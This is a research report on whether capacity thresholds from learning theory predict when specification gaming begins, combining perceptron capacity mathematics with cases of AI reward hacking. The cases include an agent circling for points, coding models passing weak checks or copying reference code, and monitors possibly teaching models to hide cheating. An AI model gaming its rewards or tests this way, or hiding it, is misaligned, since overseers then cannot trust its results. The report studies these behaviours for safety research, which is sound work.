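# Can capacity thresholds from learning theory predict when specification gaming begins?

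## The question and the terms it needs

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. They had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more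 than human players.

If designers knew in advance when specification gaming would begin, they could repair the objective first or choose a different way of training. A clean test on a weak system does not rule out gaming by a stronger one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong objective that a poorer algorithm would miss. Repairing the objective afterwards is also difficult. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) write in *SimHack* that, for language models learning to write code, loopholes become harder to close as training tasks grow more complex, and a monitor that penalises cheating during training may teach the model to hide it.

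Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a model can learn from data, might help predict when specification gaming begins because it can calculate limits on learning. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes simplified models in which researchers can compute the error on new data from the ratio of examples to model size, and can locate sharp transitions between regimes where a task is learnable and those where it is not. The question is whether such limits also mark the point where gaming starts.

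### Four meanings of capacity

Informally, a model's capacity is how much it can fit, regardless of what it has learned. A neural network has a fixed number of adjustable weights, and training searches for values that reproduce the training examples. Many settings work when there are many weights and few examples, and there may be none that work once there are too many examples. But people use "capacity" for at least four different quantities, and a result about one does not apply to the others without further argument.

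In the strictest sense, the capacity threshold is the load above which a network can no longer fit arbitrary labels. The load, written α, is the number of training examples divided by the number of adjustable weights or, in some models, by the number of input dimensions. Labels are arbitrary if, for example, a coin toss decides whether each training example is labelled +1 or −1. No rule then connects the label to the input, so the network can only memorise. Physicists have calculated the threshold for simple networks such as the perceptron, which has a single layer of weights.

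The interpolation threshold is the model size, or the load, at which training error first reaches zero on a given dataset. It depends on the labels as well as on the network. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a setting that makes the difference easy to see. A fraction ε of their labels is random, and the rest follow the rule

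y = sign(w⋆ · x / √d),

where x is an input with d coordinates and w⋆ is a hidden vector of weights. At ε = 1 every label is random, and fitting them is the memorisation problem just described. At ε = 0 a linear network with d weights can fit any number of examples, since the setting w = w⋆ reproduces every label. The same network at the same load can therefore be far past its capacity threshold and still able to reach zero training error.

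A threshold can also easily mislead readers who misunderstand how the load is defined. Farné and colleagues define α as n/d, the number of examples per input dimension. One of their networks has p adjustable weights, with p/d = κ, so it has α/κ examples per weight. At α = 4 and κ = 8, that is half an example per weight, but a reader who thought α was the number of examples per weight would think the network was heavily overloaded.

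A third quantity is storage capacity, the maximum number of bits a network can hold about its data. A random ±1 label carries one bit, so a network that reproduces n of them must hold at least n bits. Measuring storage in bits makes it possible to compare a network that memorises labels with a language model that memorises text. A particular training run may leave much of this capacity unused.

General capability is how well a system performs across tasks. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of reward hacking in coding agents, uses the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as a coarse proxy for it. Better data or longer training can raise a model's capability without adding weights, and so without changing how many arbitrary labels the network could fit. Terminology in the experiments blurs this distinction. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt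 (2022) use "model capacity" to mean the number of parameters, which they vary by two to four orders of magnitude, and they caution that larger models are not always more capable. A parameter count helps determine a load but is not enough on its own to locate a threshold.

### Shortcuts and specification gaming

A shortcut is a solution that fits the training signal but relies on a feature or trick that fails outside it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their position. At least three rules solve the training images, based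 on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the data favours it. The choice among rules that fit equally well depends on other things, such as the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

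The boat is a different case, because circling the lagoon earned more points than racing did. More data from the same game would only have confirmed that. Reward hacking is the name for specification gaming in which the stated objective is a reward used in training or evaluation. The score that training optimises is the proxy reward, and the outcome that the designers want is the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition: optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if an increase in its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Write J for the expected total reward of a policy, that is, of a rule for choosing actions. Then for every pair of policies π and π′ under consideration,

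J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π).

Usage of these terms varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for behavior that models learn during training. It separately studies gaming in deployment, when a trained model exploits a flaw in the task it is given.

Some cases of reward hacking look more like the star and the moon than like the boat. In the coding tasks of Deng and colleagues, a program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the reference tests or a weaker check that the model can cheat, so an honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5. The outcome then depends on which of them the model produces more often and which one training reinforces. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a system for writing fast code for graphics processors, gives a lopsided example. In early experiments,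 a smaller model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to improve on. When it could not write correct code of its own, the copies were probably the only attempts with any positive reward, and training amplified them.

Capacity results describe which solutions fit a fixed set of labels. They apply directly to shortcuts, where several solutions fit equally well, and perhaps by analogy to tasks where a hack and an honest answer score the same. Where gaming outscores the intended behaviour, a system may game while far below the limit of what it can fit. For example, the boat only had to learn to circle with the right timing.

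### Three claims and four curves

The proposal that capacity thresholds predict specification gaming contains three claims:

- Closeness: near the capacity threshold, wrong solutions that fit the data lie close to right ones.
- Peak: the risk of gaming is highest near the threshold and lower on either side of it.
- Forecast: a threshold measured beforehand predicts the onset of gaming in a real system.

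Theorists can check closeness exactly in a teacher–student model, where one network learns from labels that another produces, so the right answer is known. The overlap R measures how similar the two networks' weights are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Closeness does not establish a peak, because it doesn't determine which solution training will reach, and a wrong solution very close to the right one may behave almost identically and so do little harm. Even if there is a peak, it helps little with forecasting if its position varies unpredictably between tasks. The forecast could also succeed even if the closeness claim is false, since a quantity can track onset without causing it.

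Onset is the model size or training step at which gaming first becomes sustained, so identifying it requires a criterion for "sustained". Deng and colleagues place onset at the first training step where at least half of the model's sampled attempts are hacks.

A plot of gaming against capacity could take four broad shapes. One is a peak, which we would expect if gaming followed double descent, in which error on new data worsens and then improves as the number of parameters passes the interpolation threshold.

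A step would mean little or no gaming up to some point, then a sudden change. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards and found abrupt shifts in four. In one, the aim was to shorten commutes on a highway, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge from a ramp, but larger ones stopped the merging car, which kept the main road fast and left that car's passengers stuck. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures on theoretical grounds that a step occurs at a critical capability B*. Below B*, an agent would put all its resources into the task. Above it, the agent would put some into degrading the evaluation, because the marginal benefit of manipulation would exceed what the agent gives up for it. The argument for this threshold is only partial, because a full proof would have to show that the net benefit of manipulation rises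 monotonically.

Specification gaming can increase steadily without a critical point. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Pan and colleagues rewarded low health risk but treated the patient's expected cost as the true objective. Larger networks lowered the risk further and used more insulin, at a higher total cost. Their strategy did not change abruptly as network size increased.

The fourth shape is a decline. *SpecBench* compares a coding agent's results on tests it can see with its results on tests held back from it. Weak and strong models do almost equally well on the visible tests, but weak models do much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden results therefore narrows as general capability rises, though it does not close even for the strongest models. The trouble *Kevin* reports with its smaller model fits the same shape, though its larger model also found ways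 to cheat.

One result fits none of the four. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score after drifting almost equally far from their starting behaviour. The paper adds that this contradicts some other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up. Such drift measures optimisation pressure, which is how far training or selection has pushed a policy towards a high proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold" in optimisation pressure, rather than capacity, as the point past which optimising the proxy further lowers the true reward.

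These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they relate gaming to different quantities. Pan and colleagues use parameter count, the conjecture about B* concerns an agent's resources, and *SpecBench* uses an exam score. The shape of the relationship matters a great deal for forecasting. A peak or a step could coincide with a calculated threshold, but a steady rise has no onset unless someone chooses a cutoff. If gaming declines as models grow, the greater concern is small models.

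### Who asks for forecasts, and whether anyone has tested this one

In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls for theory that supplies "predictive indicators of failure", so that developers can intervene before they spend the money and cause harm. AISI asks at what scale signs of a concealed, divergent goal would spike in a model trained by reinforcement learning, and whether simple scaling laws could predict that scale. For reward hacking, it suggests training two reward models on separate sets of features and checking whether a sudden divergence between them predicts later hacking. It also asks whether measures of a network's effective complexity, taken during training, can predict abrupt changes in capability or honesty. That last question is the closest to the one in this report, but the agenda does not propose capacity thresholds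 as a predictor of gaming.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a £27 million fund. One supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method that should choose among solutions according to a known probability distribution. AISI promised another round in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

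Searches of the preprint server arXiv turn up no study that measures both a capacity threshold and the onset of gaming in the same system, though one may exist elsewhere. Pan and colleagues come close in design, since they vary network size and look for abrupt shifts, but they identify the critical sizes only after seeing the results. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, do forecast onset, using measurements taken during a training run. They ask the partly trained model whether a given program is correct, whether the tests would accept it and how one might exploit the difference. High scores on these probes precede heavy hacking. This method gives early warning once training is under way, but it does not measure capacity.

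Deng and colleagues come closest to predicting the onset of hacking in advance. They fit a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predict when hacking will take over in a model with 4 billion, under training recipes the simulator has not seen. The predicted median onset is off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. The simulator learns how rewarded attempts on one problem change behaviour on others, and does not use capacity. Their data also show variation that a capacity threshold alone would miss. With the same starting model, changing the learning rate or the order of problems moved the onset substantially. A threshold calculated from the number of weights and the set of problems would have predicted the same onset for all of these runs, because neither change affects those inputs.

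## Exact capacity thresholds and the distance between right and wrong solutions

The perceptron is simple enough for mathematicians to calculate both its capacity threshold and how far its wrong solutions lie from the right one. It takes an input x with N coordinates, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total:

output = sign(w · x).

The perceptron has one weight for each of the N input coordinates, so with P examples the load α = P/N is the number of examples per weight and per input dimension. The weights define a hyperplane (a flat surface) through the origin, and the perceptron outputs +1 on one side of it and −1 on the other.

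### Counting the labels a perceptron can fit

There are 2^P ways to attach ±1 labels to P examples. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of these labellings a perceptron can reproduce. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, notes that Ludwig Schläfli had solved the problem in 1852.

Call the count C(P, N), and suppose that any N of the points are linearly independent. Now add one more point. Every hyperplane that produced a labelling of the old points also gives the new point some label. If one of the hyperplanes behind a labelling passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt either way gives that point either label, so one old labelling becomes two. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, which means that C(P, N − 1) labellings double in this way. Hence

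C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, N) = 2, and repeating the step gives

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

Dividing by 2^P gives the share of labellings that the perceptron can fit. This share equals the probability of at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses. The number of heads is usually close to P/2, so the share is nearly 1 when N is well above P/2 and nearly 0 when N is well below it. The share is exactly one half at P = 2N, so the capacity threshold is α = 2.

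For a perceptron with 200 weights, the formula gives about a 98 percent chance that a fit exists at 360 examples, 50 percent at 400 and 3 percent at 440. In Kinzel's example, with 250 random labels and 200 weights, the chance that no fit exists is about 4 in 10^23. The drop gets steeper as the network grows, but it is a true jump only in the limit of infinite size. A fit is also easy to find, because Frank Rosenblatt's original training rule, which adjusts the weights whenever an example comes out wrong, always reaches one if one exists.

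### Gardner's volume and the threshold for binary weights

Cover's count depends on the geometry of hyperplanes and does not carry over to most other networks. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced a more general method, based on what is now called the Gardner volume. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) describes this volume as the fraction of the original weight space still compatible with the training set. Each example rules out some weights, and the capacity threshold is the load at which none are left.

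The volume varies from one training set to another, and its average can mislead. Suppose that 99 training sets allow no solution and one allows 1,000. The average is 10, although a typical set allows none. Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm of the volume, which reflects the typical case. This average is hard to compute directly, so physicists use the replica trick, which rests on the identity

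ln V = limit of (Vⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0.

For a whole number n, Vⁿ describes n copies of the network that share the same training data, and its average is feasible to calculate. Physicists then let n shrink to zero in the resulting formula. This step is not rigorous in general, but mathematicians have since confirmed several of the resulting predictions for perceptrons by other methods.

The calculation also gives the overlap q between two solutions picked at random. With continuous weights, q reaches 1 at the capacity threshold. *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (Franz, Hwang and Urbani, 2018) describes this as the volume of solutions shrinking to a point.

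If every weight must instead be +1 or −1, there are 2^N possible settings. Each random label rules out half of them on average, so αN labels leave an average of 2^((1−α)N). This suggests a threshold at α = 1, which is also the most that N one-bit weights could store, but the true threshold is about 0.833. *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* (Huang, 2024), which uses the physicists' name for the binary version, explains the difference. The solutions for any one training set surround a common centre, whose position varies from set to set. Unusual positions allow exponentially more solutions than typical ones, and they dominate the average number of solutions.

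A symmetric variant avoids this problem. It requires the weighted sum to fall within a band around zero, so flipping the sign of every weight turns one solution into another, and the solutions are always centred on zero. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová, 2019) showed that the simple average gives the correct capacity threshold for this variant, assuming a numerical hypothesis. Researchers have often proved results for the symmetric variant first.

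Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method in 1989 to predict a capacity of about 0.833, but proving it took more than three decades. Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved that the capacity is at least this large, and Huang proved that it is no larger. Each proof relied on the condition that an explicit function stays below zero, which computer plots suggested but had not proved. In *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, Shmalo (2026) proved both conditions using interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps guaranteed upper and lower bounds on every number. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

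### Isolated solutions and rare clusters

Solutions with binary weights remain apart even near the capacity threshold. Huang, Wong and Kabashima (2013) calculated in *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* that at α = 0.82, two typical solutions still differ in about 22 percent of their weights. With continuous weights, this distance falls to zero at capacity.

Almost every binary solution is also isolated. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that at every positive load, getting from a typical solution to any other requires changing at least some fixed fraction of the N weights. This is because any solution has about √N examples that it only just gets right. Every weight affects every example, so flipping a single weight gives each of these examples a fair chance of becoming wrong. The probability that they all stay right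 is about e^(−c√N), where c is a constant. If k weights flip, the probability that every example stays right is about e^(−c√(kN)). The number of ways to choose k weights grows with k, but too slowly to offset the falling probability while k is a small fraction of N.

Efficient algorithms can find some solutions, even though isolation should make them hard to find, because a search that changes a few weights at a time has no nearby solutions to guide it. Li, Schramm and Zhou (2025), in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, proved that their method works up to α = 0.1, where the previous best proof reached only 0.005. They also cite simulations in which belief propagation, an algorithm that passes estimates back and forth between weights and examples, succeeds up to about 0.74. No known efficient algorithm works much closer to 0.833.

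This is because these algorithms find atypical solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that at low loads a connected cluster of solutions stretches across almost the whole weight space. One can cross it by changing one weight at a time without misfitting any example, and an efficient algorithm can reach it. Gong and Li's theorem implies that any such cluster contains a vanishing share of all solutions.

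*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) shows that the bias toward rare solutions is unavoidable for a broad class of methods called stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data changes slightly. Any stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution will almost never return an isolated one. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) gives a similar result for algorithms that must fix each weight before seeing the rest of the data.

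Researchers often use the overlap gap property to prove that algorithms fail. In its simplest form, the property means that solutions can be close together or far apart but never at certain distances in between, even when they belong to slightly different training sets. As one training set changes step by step into an unrelated one, a stable algorithm's output also moves in small steps, ending far from where it started. At some stage the output would have to enter the range of distances where there are no solutions, so the algorithm must fail on at least one of the training sets.

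Some versions of the argument compare more than two solutions at once. For the symmetric variant, Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* that, once the allowed band was narrow enough for the load, even rare, well-connected solutions had no other solutions within certain ranges of distance from them.

*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) notes that the property rigorously implies that stable algorithms fail. Other algorithms may still succeed. Gong and Li give the example of random XORSAT, a puzzle made of equations between variables that are 0 or 1. Several kinds of local search provably fail on it once the solutions become frozen, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, still solves it.

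These results limit what we can infer about training by counting solutions. Even if nearly all solutions had some undesirable property, an algorithm might still reach a rare cluster without it. It could also reach a cluster where the property was common.

### Wrong students and their distance from the teacher

Random labels have no right solution, so the claim about how close wrong solutions are to the right one needs a different setting. In this setting, a teacher with N binary weights B (each ±1) labels random inputs, and a student with N binary weights W is fitted to those labels. Their overlap is R = B · W/N, and they differ in a fraction (1 − R)/2 of their weights.

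The two networks disagree on inputs that fall between their hyperplanes. The angle between the hyperplanes is arccos(R), so the student gives the wrong answer to a new random input with probability

ε(R) = arccos(R)/π.

The student therefore fits all αN training examples with probability (1 − ε(R))^(αN). For large N, the number of students at overlap R is about e^(N S(R)), where S is the entropy

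S(R) = −((1+R)/2) ln((1+R)/2) − ((1−R)/2) ln((1−R)/2).

Multiplying the two gives the average number of students at overlap R that fit every example. It is about e^(N g(R)), with

g(R) = S(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

Physicists call this the annealed calculation because it averages the number of solutions rather than its logarithm. If g(R) is negative, the average is exponentially small, and almost no training set has a perfect student at overlap R. Solving g(R) = 0 for α gives the load at which perfect students at that overlap disappear.

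| Overlap R | Weights that differ from the teacher's | New answers wrong | Load at which these students vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.68 |

Students that almost match the teacher are ruled out early. When a small fraction δ of a student's weights differs from the teacher's, its error is about 2√δ/π, which is much larger than δ. Changing 0.5 percent of the weights, for example, changes 4.5 percent of the answers, so the student soon gets a training example wrong. There are also relatively few such students. Students at R = 0.7 make more mistakes, but there are so many of them that some continue to fit the training data for longer.

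The last wrong students disappear near α = 1.448. Their overlap with the teacher is about 0.70, so about 15 percent of their weights differ from the teacher's and they get about 25 percent of new answers wrong. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) notes that below that load the teacher is isolated like the typical wrong solutions, and only its error on new data distinguishes it.

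The annealed value is an upper bound, because a few unusual training sets with many wrong students can again inflate the average. The replica method, which describes typical training sets, puts the transition at about 1.245. *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* explains that beyond this point, only the teacher's weights fit the training set.

Neither value matches the binary perceptron's capacity threshold for random labels, α = 0.833. Above that threshold it can no longer fit random labels, but exponentially many wrong students still fit the teacher's labels until α reaches about 1.245. Wrong solutions therefore run out at a value of α about 50% higher than random-label capacity would predict.

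### Smooth learning, sudden learning and metastable states

The jump at 1.245 is a first-order transition, meaning that a typical student's error drops directly from a substantial value to zero.

With continuous weights, the student improves smoothly as examples are added. If two sets of weights both fit the training data, so does every mixture of the two, because a weighted average of positive numbers is positive. An unbroken path of perfect fits therefore connects any wrong student that fits the data to the teacher. For a student drawn at random from all those that fit, results from Benatti and colleagues imply that overlap with the teacher grows as about 2α/π when there are few examples, and that error falls as about 0.625/α when there are many. At α = 10, the student gets about 6 percent of new answers wrong. Learning stays smooth even at α = 2, where the network loses the ability to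 fit random labels.

Learning can be sudden even with continuous weights. Benatti and colleagues study a perceptron whose output switches repeatedly between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows, like a square wave. When the switching is frequent enough, the network learns the rule abruptly. At a frequency of 3 in their units, the overlap jumps from 0.006 to 0.97 at α = 3.21, and the error drops from almost exactly 50 percent to 19 percent. A higher frequency lets the network store more random labels but also delays learning the rule. In this model, greater capacity therefore prolongs the period in which a network can fit every example and still have learned almost nothing.

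A learner may also stay with a wrong solution after the right one has become dominant. Kinzel explains why, using a binary student that trains with a great deal of random noise. Its behaviour depends on the free energy

f(R) = α ε(R) − T S(R),

where T measures the noise. The first term favours weights that make few errors, and the second favours overlaps at which there are many possible weights. The teacher, at R = 1, always sits at a minimum of f. For α/T below 1.69 there is a deeper minimum at a lower overlap, where students are less accurate but far more numerous.

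Between 1.69 and 2.08 the teacher's minimum is deeper, but the wrong minimum still exists as a metastable state. A student that begins with random weights has an overlap near zero, so it reaches the wrong minimum first. To leave it, the student must pass through weights with a higher free energy, and the expected time to do so grows exponentially with the size of the network. At 2.08 the barrier disappears and the student moves to the teacher's minimum. Kinzel's formula implies that just before this happens, the student still gets about 19 percent of new answers wrong.

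These two values apply only when the noise is very high. Without noise, *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) places the change of dominance at 1.245 and the end of the metastable state at about 1.492. The second value is less certain because the calculation's simplifying assumptions no longer hold past 1.245, where it gives the metastable state a negative entropy, which would mean less than one solution. The negative entropy also suggests that a student stuck in this state no longer fits every training example. If so, it could be detected from its training error, unlike a wrong student below 1.245.

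The delay can be much longer in the square-wave perceptron. Benatti and colleagues ran a message-passing algorithm that started with no information about the teacher, and it stayed in the wrong state after the right one had become dominant. At a frequency of 3, the right state becomes dominant at a load of 3.21, but by their approximate formula the wrong state ends only at a load of roughly 40. Franz and colleagues describe the same sequence in multilayer networks with a first-order transition, which leave a "learning-by-heart" phase only once it becomes unstable. Predicting when a system will stop using a wrong solution would therefore require considering how it trains as well as which solutions fit its data.

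### How close the wrong solutions are

Whether the closeness claim holds depends on how we measure closeness. Wrong students that fit the data have exactly the same training score as the teacher. This is also true far below the threshold, where there are many more such students, so equal scores don't show that a network is near capacity.

In the continuous perceptron, the students that still fit the training examples have weights closer and closer to the teacher's as the load rises. In the binary perceptron, the wrong students nearest the teacher are among the first to be ruled out, which leaves an empty region around it. In the annealed calculation, the last wrong students to be ruled out still differ from the teacher in 15 percent of their weights.

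The distance between two solutions' weights is also a poor measure of how differently they behave. An overlap of 0.97 corresponds to an error of 8 percent in an ordinary perceptron but 19 percent in the square-wave version. In a network with hidden layers, swapping two hidden units can change many weights without changing any output.

Similarity of outputs matters most for specification gaming because it determines how much harm a wrong solution does, and the claim is weakest for this kind of similarity. The last wrong binary students get a quarter of new answers wrong, half the error rate of guessing. Wrong continuous students do come to resemble the teacher, but they become less harmful as they do.

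These models do not support the peak claim either. For a student drawn at random from those that fit the examples, the expected error never rises as examples are added, so it does not peak at α = 0.833 for binary weights or at α = 2 for continuous ones. The error can behave differently if the student is chosen in another way.

### Finite networks and structured data

All these thresholds describe infinitely large networks. In a finite network the transitions are gradual, as Cover's formula shows for 200 weights. Huang, Wong and Kabashima point out that solutions in a finite binary perceptron may not be completely isolated, which helps to explain why local search can succeed when the network is small and the load moderate. One such algorithm fails at lower loads as the number of weights grows, so experiments on small networks may make the problem look easier than it is in large ones.

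The calculations also assume random inputs, with no structure for a network to exploit. They assume that the student network has the same design as its teacher, but a real network may be unable to represent the intended rule. Most of the counts treat every solution as equally likely, whereas training favours some over others.

For specification gaming, the most important omission from these models is a shortcut. The wrong students have nothing in common except that they fit the data. Their errors are scattered, and no feature of the inputs favours one wrong student over another. A shortcut, such as the position of the stars and moons, is a rule that many networks trained on the same data may learn. Even the rules-and-facts model, which adds random labels to a teacher's rule, contains no such competing rule.

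## Solvable models that contain both a rule and a shortcut

Random-label capacity doesn't depend on whether a dataset contains a shortcut. For example, two datasets could have the same inputs, but with one coordinate that agrees with the correct label 99 percent of the time in the first and half the time in the second. Only the first contains a shortcut, but a perceptron has the same capacity on both, two examples per weight, because the calculation replaces the real labels with random ones. To learn whether a network near capacity relies on a shortcut, theorists need a model with both a correct rule and a shortcut that also does well in training. They also need a measure of which one the network uses on new inputs. Several solvable models have some of these features, and a few have all of them.

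### Rules, facts and the limit of memorisation

In their rules-and-facts model, Farné and colleagues draw a share ε of the training labels at random and take the rest from a linear teacher. They call the random labels facts, by analogy with things a language model has to store one by one, such as the name of a capital city. The training data do not mark which labels are facts, so the learner cannot distinguish them from noise. Facts differ from noise in how the trained network is scored. The memorisation error is the share of facts whose label the network fails to return, and the generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which its label differs from the teacher's.

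For a perceptron the two aims conflict. Weights equal to the teacher's would bring the generalisation error to zero but get half the facts wrong. The balance depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights, of strength λ, that is added to the error minimised in training. The memorisation error is lowest when λ is close to zero and rises steadily with λ. The generalisation error falls until λ reaches some intermediate value, then rises.

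Whether the perceptron can recall every fact as λ approaches zero depends on the load and on the loss function, the formula that turns mistakes into a number. The hinge loss asks only that each output have the right sign and a sufficient margin. With this loss, Farné and colleagues find that the perceptron recalls every fact up to the load α that solves

1 = α [1/2 − ((1 − ε)/π) arctan(α(1 − ε)/π)].

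At ε = 1 the second term vanishes, so α = 2, the capacity that Cover's count and Gardner's method both give. At ε = 0.1 the solution is about 3.81. The arctangent is then 0.829 and the bracket is 0.2625, and 3.81 × 0.2625 is 1.00. Solving the equation for other values of ε gives the following limits.

| Share of random labels, ε | Highest load at which the perceptron fits every label | Random labels per weight at that load |
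|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 3.81 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.09 |

As facts become rarer, the threshold rises, but the perceptron can store fewer facts because the examples that follow the rule also constrain its weights. At ε = 0.1, it stores 0.38 random labels per weight alongside the rule, so random-label capacity would overestimate the number of exceptions it can store by a factor of about five.

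The square loss penalises any departure from the exact values +1 and −1, and a perceptron trained with it recalls every fact only below α = 1, whatever the value of ε. At ε = 0.1, the same network on the same data therefore has a threshold of 1 or 3.81, depending on the loss function.

With the square loss and almost no penalty, errors on the rule peak at the threshold. According to the model's equations, at ε = 0.1 the perceptron gets about 16 percent of new answers wrong at α = 4, 40 percent at α = 1.1 and close to 50 percent at α = 1. Choosing the best λ removes this peak. The extra errors are scattered, because the random labels don't push the perceptron toward any particular wrong rule.

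Farné and colleagues solve the model for kernel methods as well, which label a new input according to its similarity to each training example. The kernels they study correspond to infinitely wide networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Let K(r) be the similarity of two inputs whose normalised dot product is r. In high dimensions two different random inputs are almost perpendicular, so r is close to 0, while an input compared with itself has r = 1. Only two numbers then matter:

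μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

The first, μ₁, sets how strongly the kernel responds to slight similarities between different inputs. These similarities let the model generalize the teacher's rule from training examples to new ones. The second, μ⋆, measures the extra similarity that an input has with itself. This extra similarity lets the model store a fact by correcting its output on one training example while leaving its other outputs almost unchanged.

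If μ⋆ is above zero, the kernel recalls every fact as λ approaches zero, at any load and any ε, so it has no memorisation threshold. Networks of finite width do have one, because they need enough weights per input dimension to recall every fact.

Even without a threshold, the two numbers still affect how well the model learns the rule. For the square loss, the generalisation error is lowest when

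λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1],

provided that μ⋆² does not already exceed the right-hand side. For learning the rule, μ⋆² thus does the same job as the penalty. At ε = 0.1 the bracket equals 0.94. The ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² is about 0.36 for a kernel built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. It is about 0.09 for one built from erf units, which follow a smooth S-shaped curve. Both kernels need a positive λ to learn the rule as well as possible, and the penalty costs them some facts. A kernel with a ratio of exactly 0.94 needs no penalty, so it can recall every fact and still learn the rule as well as any of these kernels. With a higher ratio, a kernel recalls everything but learns the rule less well.

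Farné and colleagues tested the pattern on photographs, with cats labelled +1, dogs labelled −1 and cars labelled at random. Kernels with fixed features showed a similar trade-off, but it shrank when a network learned its own features. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on 6,144 pictures, including 1,228 of cars, then refitted its last layer with different penalty strengths. The version that best distinguished cats from dogs still reproduced every car's label. The theory may therefore be too pessimistic about how trained networks divide their capacity between the rule and memorization.

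### Why a memorised fact is not a shortcut

Storing a fact changes the answer to only one input, so it cannot cause the systematic errors on many new inputs that a shortcut does. Learning that a particular car has the label +1, for example, does not give the network another way to tell cats from dogs. The threshold of 3.81 is therefore only a limit on recall, and shortcut use cannot peak or begin there.

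However, memorisation can also help a shortcut persist when the data already contain one. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. In the paper's mathematical version, each input has a core feature (the animal), a spurious feature (the background) and noise unique to that example. The background matches the animal in 90 percent of training examples but only half of test examples. The background feature also has a larger scale, so the model learns it first.

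Whether the model keeps relying on the shortcut depends on the noise. Without noise, the model cannot single out the exceptions, such as cows on sand, so it must shift its weight to the core feature to fit them, and it then does well on new examples. With enough noise to tell examples apart, it can memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. Training accuracy approaches 100 percent in both cases, but when the model memorises the exceptions, its answers on new inputs almost always follow the background.

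The relevant capacity is how many exceptions to the shortcut the network can memorise. With 10,000 examples, 10 percent of them exceptions, a network that uses the shortcut has to store about 1,000 labels, so a threshold calculated for 10,000 random labels would be far off. The theorem compares a case where memorisation is impossible with one where it is easy. It suggests that the shortcut survives once the exceptions fit into memory, but it does not give the load at which this happens.

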